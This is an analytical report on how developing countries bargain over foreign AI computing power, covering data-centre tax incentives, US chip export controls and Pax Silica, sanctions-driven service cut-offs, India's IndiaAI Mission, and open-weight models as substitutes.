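In the 1,000-rack example, tax was more than half of what the host country's residents gained. Many governments give up that tax to attract investment. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from Indian data centres. If the host in the example did the same, its residents' gain would fall from $422 million a year to $190 million, while GDP would still rise by $2.2 billion.

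Foreign companies have to sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which leaves India some income to tax from its own large market. A small country may not be able to rely on the same safeguard, because if most of the customers are abroad, a similar tax holiday could cover nearly all of the profit.

Uzbekistan offers data centre investors discounted electricity. Such discounts are an especially poor bargain for the host country if the price is below the cost of supply. In the example, halving the electricity price would save the operator $52.5 million a year, or 2.4% of its revenue. If the seller were a state utility, residents would lose more than a quarter of the $190 million they receive apart from tax. Selling the electricity also benefits the country only if it has power to spare. Otherwise the data centre takes electricity that factories and households would have bought.

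An incentive can still decide where a company builds when two places are almost equally attractive. In the Carnegie model, typical American state tax incentives are worth about as much as the Emirates' narrow lead over the United States. A government could therefore win the site by offering a little more than its neighbour. But if the neighbour matches the offer, the company builds where it would have built anyway and pays less tax.

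A tax incentive is worthwhile if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere and the host still gains something. Governments rarely know whether this is so, and the company has good reason to say it will go elsewhere. Northern Virginia can tax its data centres heavily with little risk of losing them, because so many networks and customers are already nearby.

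## How dependence on foreign computing power affects a country's bargaining position

A government can put pressure on a foreign partner that would find it hard to end the relationship, just as Northern Virginia can tax data centres that would find it hard to move. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives a country power over its partner when the partner would suffer more if the trade stopped.

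Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. A threat to stop trading would therefore have worried the Bulgarian government much more than the German one.

Dependence on foreign computing power comes more from how much buyers gain from it and how long it would take to replace than from how much they spend on it. A contractor in Manila might spend 5% of its revenue on a model hosted in Virginia and still be unable to serve its clients without it.

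Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a study by the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu, who found that across trade as a whole, China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while American influence is small for the size of the US economy. Compute could narrow that gap, because the United States has 72% of the world's compute and American firms design most of the chips.

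Hirschman (1978) later criticised his own theory in *Beyond asymmetry*. He pointed out that the weaker country usually gives the relationship more attention because it has more at stake, so it may work harder to escape than the stronger country works to stop it.

### Watching and cutting off

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) covers networks, which tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A government with jurisdiction over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect", named after a prison design that lets one guard see every inmate). It can also cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). Both effects depend on domestic law that allows the government to give orders to the hub's operator.

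Farrell and Newman compare two networks. Banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, and the United States and its allies can both monitor that traffic and exclude banks from it, as long as they agree. On the internet, the United States could obtain data from American companies without its allies' help, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. The last two rows of the table extend their reasoning to AI:

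| Network | Can the United States watch it? | Can it cut others off? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment messages between banks | Yes, with its allies | Yes, with its allies |
| Internet traffic, as of 2019 | Yes, alone | No |
| Cloud and AI services of American companies | Yes, though encryption can hide some content | Yes, through sanctions |
| New American AI chips | Very little once a foreign buyer has them | Yes, through export controls |

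An AI service could reveal more than a payment message does. A bank's customers describe their problems to the service, and a ministry might use it to draft policy. Even without reading any of this, the operator knows which bank or ministry is using the service and roughly how much computing it uses. Banks and ministries can hide some of the content with confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while processing it.

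IFP, an American think tank that advised the government on AI exports, recommends selling cloud services rather than chips to countries that are not close allies, partly because an American company that runs the data centre can check customers' identities, keep records of use and withdraw access. The company loses this oversight and control if it ships the chips to a foreign owner.

The two ways of cutting a country off also work at different speeds. A cloud company can disconnect a customer within hours, but a ban on new chips takes months or years to hurt, because the country's installed chips keep running and it falls behind only as the rest of the world adds more.

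AI services have no single hub like SWIFT, however. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities with many suppliers from their theory, and routine AI work, such as answering hotel guests' questions, is close to such a commodity. A buyer can also move from Amazon to Google, although both have to obey the US government.

### What an alternative is worth

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This advantage can be large.

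Suppose access to an AI service is worth 100 to a country and costs the supplier 10 to provide, so a deal creates a gain of 90. If the country has no alternative and the two sides split the gain equally, each gets 45, so the country pays 55.

Now suppose the country could use a substitute worth 60 to it after all costs, such as an open-weight model on its own machines. It will not accept a deal that leaves it with less than 60, which is its outside option. The deal now adds only 30 to what the country could have anyway. Each side gets half of that, so the country keeps 75 and pays 25. In general:

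price = supplier's cost + ½ × (value − supplier's cost − outside option)

| Value of the substitute | Price | Country keeps | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 55 | 45 | 45 |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 25 | 75 | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The country buys from the original supplier in every row, except possibly the last, where the two offers are equally good. Even if unused, a substitute worth 60 saves the country 30, so it would be worth paying up to 30 to keep it available.

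Banning the substitute would raise the price from 25 back to 55, even though the country wasn't using it. The supplier's government might make such a ban a condition of selling chips, for example by requiring the buyer to avoid Chinese equipment. A partial ban would also raise the price, to 40 if it cut the substitute's value to 30. A government that accepts the condition should therefore ask for something in return, such as lower tariffs or military help.

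The equal split is an assumption, and the result also depends on when the country can use its substitute. The formula suits an open-weight model, which the country can run while the talks continue. If the country has to abandon the talks for good to sign with a rival, economists often use a different bargaining model, in which a substitute matters only if it beats the deal the country would get without one. The country could already get 45 without a substitute, so one worth 40 would change nothing, while one worth 60 would leave it with 60.

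A country's outside option can also get worse after the first contract. Leicht explains in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that AI developers want to make switching hard, for example by supplying chips that run their own models especially well. If switching costs 20, the substitute worth 60 is worth only 40 at renewal, and the price rises from 25 to 35.

Competition between suppliers lowers prices but may not protect a country from political pressure. If a service is worth 100 to a country and costs 10 to supply, two American companies offering it should undercut each other until the price is close to 10, leaving the country a gain of almost 90. But a single order from the American government could cut off both suppliers. The country would then lose almost 90, while the companies would lose almost no profit. With one supplier charging 55, a cut-off would cost each side 45. Cheap AI can therefore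 make a country easier to pressure, unless it has a substitute that the American government cannot block.

### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and related technology since 2018, according to the World Bank. The restrictions first applied mainly to China, but in January 2025 President Biden's Commerce Department extended them to most of the world with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule.

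The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Emirates, faced a limit of roughly 50,000 chips each through 2027, about 0.25% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Large cloud companies could get permission to exceed the limits, but American ones had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States.

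A government could double its chip limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. The United States was explicitly using the bargaining position in the example, since it made chips scarce through the rule and then offered more of them in exchange for policy changes.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Nvidia and other sellers had also lobbied against it, and opponents warned that buyers would turn to China. The rule's limits on chip exports would have given the United States leverage over about 120 countries, but would also have given those countries a reason to look for substitutes.

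Deals with individual governments largely replaced the general limits. In May 2025, the Emirates reached an agreement for a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 5,000 MW, enough for about 2.5 million of the advanced chips then on sale, or about 50 times the withdrawn limit. IFP notes that American officials spent a year on intensive talks with the Emirates before that deal and could not do the same in dozens of markets. As Hirschman's point about attention suggests, a government that matters less to the United States may wait a long time for an offer.

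The Trump administration kept its controls on chip exports to China but also began to sell exceptions. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Earlier that year, Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip. A country with a long-term plan may refuse a good offer because each purchase takes business from its own chipmakers and makes them less likely to develop a better substitute later.

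### Offers of access

The United States also tries to make its systems attractive to other countries. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which supports packages of American chips, models, applications and security software. Companies with approved packages can get federal loans, faster export licences and diplomatic help.

IFP's assessment from early 2026 suggests that the programme had limited means. The Commerce Department invited proposals months late. The two agencies likely to provide finance had about $305 billion for the next six years, which also had to pay for energy, transport and other projects. The five American hyperscalers expected to spend more than twice that in 2026 alone. Government money is therefore unlikely to decide where most data centres go, though it could matter in a smaller market that companies would otherwise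 ignore.

IFP describes a tension between the American aim of long-term adoption and many governments' fear of lock-in. It names Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria among the countries with strong reasons to balance American and Chinese offers. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of economic diplomacy, told the Hudson Institute that opponents were weaponising supply chains and using dependency "as a leash". He also said that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". Governments could apply his warning about dependency to American suppliers too.

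Helberg leads Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories to its declaration at the launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. The table lists 23 of them:

| Joined | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
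| By the end of June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Panama, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates, European Union |

Taiwan supports the principles through a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*.

The World Bank found that the countries that had signed before the June expansion tended to rely on the United States for defence and trade, while the United States depended much less on them as export markets. The Bank argues that such dependence can shape a country's choice of technology even without a threat. It compares the pattern with the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on genetically modified organisms, which countries close to the European Union ratified early and countries close to the United States supported late or never.

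That pattern doesn't show whether governments acted under pressure or because they agreed with the United States. A government that hosts American troops may share American views on China, or may want investment, as the World Bank acknowledges. Two of the founding members, Israel and Singapore, had faced chip limits under the diffusion rule, so they also had a clear interest in better access to chips.

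The European Union is a more revealing case because the European Commission signed the Pax Silica pact in June 2026, two weeks after publishing an agenda for depending less on foreign technology, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. France had called the pact colonisation. Before the signing, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argued that the United States was concentrating on individual European countries, above all the Netherlands, and that the lack of a common European chip policy weakened the Union's position.

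Signing Pax Silica formally commits a government to little. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the initiative but reports criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results. The concession that most directly affects policy may be in the separate AI statement that 35 countries signed in June. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to favouring growth over strict regulation of AI. A country that later wanted tough rules for American AI companies would have to explain why its position had changed.

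Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The United States signed with Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. Five of them had faced limits under the diffusion rule.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no public record of how much of a planned $250 million Pax Silica fund Congress had approved or the State Department had spent. Even the full amount would pay for about a tenth of a 100 MW data centre. The State Department also proposed spending up to $50 million on Silicon Highway, a system that would combine shipping records and customs declarations to identify suspicious cargo, starting in Panama. Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce export controls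 on AI chips and minerals. If it spreads to other ports, it would be a new example of the panopticon effect.

### When a company disconnects a customer

Several companies have already withdrawn software or cloud services because of sanctions:

| Customer | What happened | Whose sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe users in Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe announced that it would close every account, then obtained an American licence and kept serving them | United States |
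| Russian companies, 2024 | Microsoft told them it would end access to dozens of cloud products | European Union |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, 2025 | Microsoft cut off email and other services, then restored them within days after Nayara went to court | European Union |
| The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | The Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account; Microsoft denied suspending services to the court | United States |

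The Nayara case is the most worrying for a firm in Manila. An American company cut off an Indian customer because of European sanctions, which neither Indian nor American law required it to enforce in India. Companies that fear penalties may stop more service than the law requires, so a customer could lose service even if no government meant to target it. The company's quick reversal also shows that a large country's courts and market can influence a supplier.

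These cases are weaker evidence about AI as a political weapon because they mostly involve ordinary office software, and the customers were either under sanctions or connected to someone who was. None shows a government cutting off a friendly country's AI to win a trade dispute.

A single firm may sensibly do little about such a risk. Suppose a contractor with $20 million of yearly revenue has a 1% chance each year of losing its AI service for a month. A month's revenue is about $1.7 million, so the expected loss is about $17,000 a year, too little to justify much spending on a backup system. A government, however, has to consider that every contractor could lose service at once. Outsourcing is about 8% of Philippine GDP, so if the whole industry depended on American models, a one-month stoppage could cost about 0.7% of a year's GDP. The court responded by starting to replace Microsoft's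 office software with an open-source package.

### Minerals

A country that depends on foreign AI can still have something the supplier needs. Developing countries produce several of the raw materials for chips and data centres, but the World Bank argues that these materials seldom give them much bargaining power. Most lack the plants to process what they mine, and companies cannot always extract known reserves at a profit.

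China's controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, are the best test of this argument. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Car factories in several countries reduced or paused production within weeks. That October, China announced wider controls that would cover foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

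The two governments reached a truce within a month. China suspended the October measures until November 2026. For a year, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China therefore used minerals to win a concession on American technology controls.

The episode supports the World Bank's point about processing. The United States has a large rare-earth mine in California, but for years its owner sent much of the output to China, which does about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth refining. China's power came from its refineries, and American ore offered little protection without refineries to process it. The Netherlands has a comparable position in chips that doesn't depend on minerals, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

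Using this power also encourages buyers to replace the supplier. In July 2025, the American government agreed to buy a stake in the owner of the Californian mine and guaranteed it a minimum price. China's position will probably last for some time because new refineries take years to build, but each new round of controls makes such investments more attractive.

A developing country can sometimes acquire the missing step. Indonesia, the world's largest nickel producer, banned exports of raw ore in 2020, and foreign companies built many smelters there. But Chinese firms own much of this industry, so part of the profit and know-how remains foreign. A country with a small share of the world's ore would probably lose its customers to other mines if it imposed a similar ban.

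### Data and markets

Data may be a weaker bargaining chip than AI developers' demand for it suggests. The World Bank observes that in many developing countries, data is scattered across government agencies and informal businesses. It is also often in dozens or hundreds of languages, many with too few speakers to justify a specialised model.

Data also gives its seller less leverage than ore does, because a mining country can stop next month's shipment, but a developer that has copied a data set can keep using it. A government would have to get most of what it wanted before handing the data over, or offer new records each year. Customers also give foreign AI companies some data just by using their products, so a developer may not need to ask the government.

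A large market is a better source of bargaining power. The World Bank notes that more than 80% of people live in developing countries, and that each additional country using a supplier's technology spreads the supplier's fixed costs and helps make its standards the usual ones. The United States and China therefore both have reason to accept less money from a country that might buy from the other.

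In the earlier example, suppose the American government values the country's choice of American technology at 20 and pays the supplier that amount in support. The gain from a deal rises to 110, and a country with no substitute pays 45 instead of 55. With a substitute worth 60, it pays 15. Rivalry between the United States and China helps a country most when it could buy from either. The Philippines relies on the United States for defence against China, so it can less credibly threaten to buy from China than Brazil or Indonesia can.

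India has a large market and close ties with the United States. It belongs to Pax Silica but still requires foreign cloud companies to serve Indian customers through a local reseller, a condition that a small country could hardly impose.

### Once the data centre is built

Land and electricity are also valuable to AI companies that cannot get them quickly at home. The Emirates used their land and electricity, along with plenty of money, to win access to advanced chips. But fewer countries can offer reliable power and demand than can offer land. IFP mentions a planned 1,000 MW data centre in Kenya, backed by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that has reportedly stalled.

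A host country may gain bargaining power after a company has built there. The World Bank describes this as the "obsolescing bargain", in which a company has many options before it invests but can't easily take its money back afterwards. The government can then raise taxes, demand more for land or power, require companies to keep data in the country or, in the extreme case, seize the site. Companies know this, so they may make shorter commitments and share less technology. This risk also helps to explain why they ask for tax holidays as long as India's, which runs until 2047.

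The theory fits mines and dams better than data centres because AI servers lose their value so quickly. The 1,000 racks in the earlier income example cost $4.5 billion to install, of which the servers are $3 billion. If servers last four years, other equipment and buildings last fifteen, and a mine of the same price lasts thirty, the value left in the country changes as follows:

| Years after opening | Servers | Buildings and other equipment | Data centre in total | Mine |
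|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2 | $1.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 4 | $0 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.9 billion |

Suppose the host doubles its tax on the operator's profit from 20% to 40% as soon as the site opens. It collects an extra $232 million a year, and the operator keeps running because it still makes $696 million after tax. But the operator might not replace the servers when they wear out. The host would then have gained $928 million over four years, but its residents would lose the $422 million a year they used to receive. That loss would exceed the gain in a little more than two years.

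A data centre operator can protect itself sooner than a mining company could. It can send its customers' requests to another data centre and ship its newest servers elsewhere, although shipping them is expensive. A government that seized the building would get the chips, but might not get the software, the models or anyone who knew how to run them.

The host country would also need new chips, and the United States could refuse to license their export if it disapproved of how the host had treated an American company. The host's bargaining position is therefore strongest soon after a large delivery and weakens as the chips age. The host is also in a stronger position if the operator has other reasons to stay, such as many local customers who need fast replies or a law that keeps their data in the country.

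Hosting data centres can also make a country a target. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that they may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf did. The host then needs protection as well as chips, and in the Gulf both come largely from the United States.

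## What developing countries can do to improve their terms

A country gets better terms for AI, and is harder to pressure, when it has alternatives. Some governments in developing countries pay for AI chips at home or plan to share them with neighbours. Others buy from several competing suppliers, use open-weight models, or put small models on phones and laptops. They can also buy AI together and write joint rules. These options cost anywhere from almost nothing to billions of dollars, and all of them leave some dependence on foreign suppliers.

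### India's national programme

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 104 billion rupees over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. The five American hyperscalers now spend that much in less than a day. India allotted 44% of the budget to computing, with a target of more than 10,000 chips (Agrawal 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*).

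Private companies such as Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta buy and install most of the chips and bid to rent them out. Approved users pay part of the rental price and the government pays the rest.

The IndiaAI Mission has far exceeded its target for chips. A minister told parliament in March 2026 that companies had made 38,231 available, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs* (2026). Many are less powerful than an H100, but even if all matched it, they would equal only about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The government's press office puts the price to users at 65 rupees an hour (roughly 70 US cents), nearly a third of the global average (PIB, *Democratising AI in India*, 2026).

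A company training a model would pay more than that. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the lowest bid for an H100 at about 140 rupees an hour. If the government pays 40%, as the Economic Times reported, the user still pays 84 rupees an hour.

Most of the chips have been idle. According to an official letter cited by the website veda.ng and also reported by the Economic Times, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of 33,099 committed chips to users, and only 7,418 (22% of those committed) were in use. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Idle time raises the owner's cost for each hour of use. In the earlier chip-hour example, that cost is $1.34 if customers use the chip 70% of the time and about $4.13 if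 they use it 22% of the time.

By 9 February 2026, almost two years into the programme, the government had given IndiaAI only 4 billion rupees, or 3.9% of the budget.

By August 2026, India's government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 chips running at once could supply that in about ten days. The total probably leaves out the largest users, because the startup Sarvam AI reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours.

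Sarvam's deal is also unusual because the government gets something back. According to press reports, it paid about 990 million rupees (roughly $11 million) of the company's computing bill with a loan that can convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* links the deal to a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. At that valuation, a 1–2% stake would be worth $15–30 million, so the government could make a profit if the valuation lasts.

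In October 2026, an official told Business Standard that India did not yet have enough demand for the chips, and that the government would probably encourage their owners to sell computing time to customers worldwide. In the next round, for 10,000 more chips, the government plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and pass it on to users. At the average price from earlier rounds, about 115 rupees an hour, buying every hour would cost 50 billion rupees, more than the whole original computing budget. The owners would then earn money even if no one used the chips, and taxpayers would bear the risk of low demand.

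Under the programme, Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and other Indian teams have launched speech, video and multilingual models. It is still unclear whether customers will choose them over cheap foreign ones. Business Standard (2026) spoke to startup executives and researchers and concluded that subsidised computing alone was unlikely to close India's capability gap.

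India still depends on foreign chips. At least 77% of the chips in the first round came from Nvidia, and such chips are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to the government's Digital India site. In July 2026, the cabinet approved a separate 1.27 trillion rupee programme for the chip industry, about twelve times the AI mission's budget, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The government's reasons include national security and more reliable supply.

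### Sharing a facility in Africa

African governments have announced larger sums but have fewer chips. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, report that 49 countries endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Divided equally, it would give each country about as much as the budget of India's whole mission. But endorsing a fund commits a government to very little, so the $60 billion is more a target than a budget.

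The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency, invested $300 million in the company Africa Data Centres, creating 31.3 MW of capacity and about 100 direct jobs. If the company used all of that power for AI, it could run about 26,000 chips at 1.2 kilowatts each. Those chips would cost another $650 million at the price in the chip-hour example, more than twice the original investment. Africa would then have more computing on its own soil, but it would have relied on American public finance for the site and probably on American designers for the chips.

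Sharing a cluster makes the most sense for countries that could not keep one busy alone. Suppose each of five countries had enough work to keep a cluster busy only 14% of the time. An hour of use would cost about $6.46 if each had its own cluster, but $1.34 if they shared one that was busy 70% of the time. Each country could buy a smaller cluster instead, but then perhaps none would have enough chips in one place to train a model.

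Neighbouring countries can also choose the site with the best power supply. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 chips would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid, but only 1,964 tonnes on Kenya's cleaner grid. Water matters less at this scale. Even in the United Arab Emirates, where they estimate the highest water use, the cluster would use about as much as 940 people need. Electricity is a more serious concern, because 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none.

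A shared computing cluster is politically difficult because the host country would have power over it, leaving its partners dependent on a neighbour instead of the United States. The partners also need data laws that let their hospitals and ministries send records across the border.

### The World Bank's objection

The World Bank argues that programmes for AI sovereignty, a government's control over the chips, data and models its country depends on, can become a "development trap". These programmes often fail to secure that control. Even if a government requires companies to store data in the country, the cloud provider's home country can still have a legal claim to it, for example in a serious criminal investigation. A local data centre still runs on foreign hardware and software, and new chipmakers struggle to match the scale of established ones.

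Building at home also creates political problems. Residents have protested against data centres in Johor, Brazil and Mexico. A company that meets resistance can build elsewhere, but a government that has promised sovereign computing has to build at home, so it must deal with the protests and pay for any delay.

The Bank's broadest objection is that AI gets cheaper when suppliers can spread their fixed costs over the world market. If many countries build their own versions of everything, each pays more, and small countries suffer most because they cannot match that scale at home. Meanwhile, the dominant firms keep selling to all of these countries.

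The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt, adapt, then advance. A country first puts existing AI to use, which requires electricity, internet access and skills. It then adapts the technology to its own languages and needs. Only a few countries need to go on to build the most advanced systems. To limit dependence, the Bank recommends using several suppliers and open-weight models, setting good data rules, and forming coalitions with similar countries.

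The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* emphasises that high public debt leaves little money for expensive AI programmes, whose full cost governments often measure poorly. A paper by the World Economic Forum and Bain & Co recommends combining local investment with trusted partnerships, according to Computer Weekly's *Davos 2026* (2026).

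India's experience supports part of the argument. Its programme bought access to chips faster than it found users for them, and India remained dependent on Nvidia. The argument about scale is less convincing here, because India's chips are a tiny part of the world's stock and most are Nvidia's, so buying them adds to Nvidia's scale. Duplicating models and chip factories is much more likely to waste money than buying chips.

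The Bank also judges these programmes by whether they achieve complete self-sufficiency, which is a demanding test. It accepts that they are rational for a country that only wants to depend less on others, and that they may help it move into more valuable parts of the industry.

### What domestic capacity is good for

Chips at home keep running if a foreign government bans new sales or orders a cloud company to disconnect a customer. The value of this protection depends on how likely and how damaging a cutoff would be. The one-month stoppage of Philippine outsourcing imagined earlier would cost about $3.4 billion in revenue. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is about $34 million. In the chip-hour example, a chip costs about $7,850 a year to own even when idle, so $34 million a year would pay for about 4,300 chips in reserve.

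That is a large cluster, and renting it out in normal times would recover some of the cost. But the 1% figure is invented, and a contract with a second supplier might give similar protection for less. A reserve also helps only if someone has already installed the software and tested it with the contractors' systems.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. An American data centre in Manila would give the Philippines more legal sovereignty but not much operational sovereignty. The country would have more operational sovereignty if its engineers could run an open-weight model on rented machines, even if those machines were in Singapore.

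The best reason for a poorer country to spend money on computing capacity before it has many users is that its engineers learn from it. Engineers who have trained and repaired a model can judge what foreign suppliers offer and switch suppliers when prices rise. A government can get much of that benefit from a small cluster, because learning depends on the work people do, not on the number of chips.

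India's idle chips could also have some value as a substitute even if they stay unused, as in the earlier bargaining example, but private firms own them and may soon rent them to foreign customers.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India should spend less on computing and more on data in its many languages. The price of AI computing falls without Indian taxpayers' help, and chips wear out, while nobody else has much reason to collect speech in small Indian languages. This is a good argument about which spending achieves most in the long run, but the change would do less to help a researcher who needs chips this year and can't afford them.

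### Sovereignty as a product

Companies now sell "sovereign" AI data centres, clouds and language models to governments. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, worry that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means.

Sovereignty can mean controlling what data crosses a country's borders, exercising authority at home, keeping outside powers out of the government's decisions, or being treated as an equal by other states. A "sovereign cloud" that stores data locally helps a government control what data leaves the country. If an American company operates it, American law can still apply to it, so it does much less to keep outside powers out.

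Yew and colleagues compare such deals with twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, under which foreign companies got exclusive rights to land and kept control of the industry. They recognise that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies come to sell one. Another difference puts the AI buyer in a worse position, because oil-producing countries could eventually nationalise the industry and still have oil underground, whereas a seized data centre soon loses its value.

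A buyer can still benefit from such a product if it knows what kind of control it is buying. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a supplier transfers and tracing what happens to the country's data. A government could require both in the contract, along with the right to run other companies' models on the same machines.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is the closest substitute for a closed foreign service. Once a company in Manila has downloaded one, the model's developer can't switch it off or raise its price. The company can also adapt it to local languages and run it through any cloud provider.

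In late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by some months. The leading ones are Chinese. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, as Sebastian Raschka wrote that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

A lag of some months matters little if the older model already does the job, but a lot if it fails more often. In the earlier support example, a model that costs $0.30 per contact and fails in 20% of contacts costs the client $63 per 100 contacts, including the cost of the agents who handle the failures. A model that costs $0.05 per contact but fails in half of them costs the client about $89 per 100.

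Using Chinese models also carries political risk. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the models' spread among American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The companies liked the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs called their use a security risk, warned that removing them later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

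The recommendations concern the United States, but they could affect a contractor in Manila. The Philippine industry sells mostly to North American clients, and a client with federal contracts might have to forbid its suppliers to use Chinese models. Without that substitute, the contractor would then pay more for the American service, as in the bargaining example.

Some of the security concern depends on how a company uses the model. South Korea's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad, which a company can prevent by running the downloaded model on its own machines. The company can't easily rule out hidden flaws or political bias, but any country's models can have those. South Korean efforts to build national models gained momentum after an American model described islands that South Korea governs as disputed with Japan.

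The supply of open-weight models could also shrink. The World Bank finds that the open share of newly released notable models has fallen steadily since 2020. In November 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported. A country would keep the models it had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind each year. The House chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, which would give other countries a second source.

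The World Bank points out that running open-weight models at scale still requires either data centres built on chips that major powers control or cloud services based in those countries. Chinese chips are becoming a possible alternative. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. But Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia in many countries.

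Small models avoid much of this problem because they run on ordinary laptops and some phones, often without an internet connection. Syed and colleagues consider them the most defensible choice for countries short of money, electricity and water. They suit narrow tasks such as translating a clinic's instructions or answering farmers' common questions. But many people in poor countries have only a basic mobile phone, which can't run even these models.

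### Buying and making rules together

In the bargaining example, ten small countries could lower the price they pay by sharing a substitute. Suppose each could run an open-weight model worth 80 to it, but doing so required a team of engineers costing 50. Alone, a country would have a substitute worth 30 and would pay 40 for the foreign service. If ten countries shared the team, each country's share of the cost would be 5, so its substitute would be worth 75 and it would pay 17.5. Combining their orders without sharing a substitute would not change the price, because the supplier's costs and the buyers' gains would grow in proportion.

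Joint purchasing also helps small countries get attention, since a supplier or an American official who has no time for one of them may have time for ten. An AI playbook that Singapore and Rwanda presented in 2024 on behalf of the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, recommends pooling demand and talent.

Countries can also improve their terms by adopting common rules. A provider that would leave one small country over a data storage law might build a regional data centre if several neighbours allowed data to be stored in any one of them. The countries have to agree first, which can take years, and each gives up some freedom to set its own rules.

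### Which option suits which country

The options differ mainly in which supplier they make less important:

| Option | Main cost | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-funded national computing | Hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it wasted if chips stand idle | Data centres abroad | New chips, and the operator if it is foreign |
| Shared regional facility | A share of the above | Data centres outside the region | New chips and the host government |
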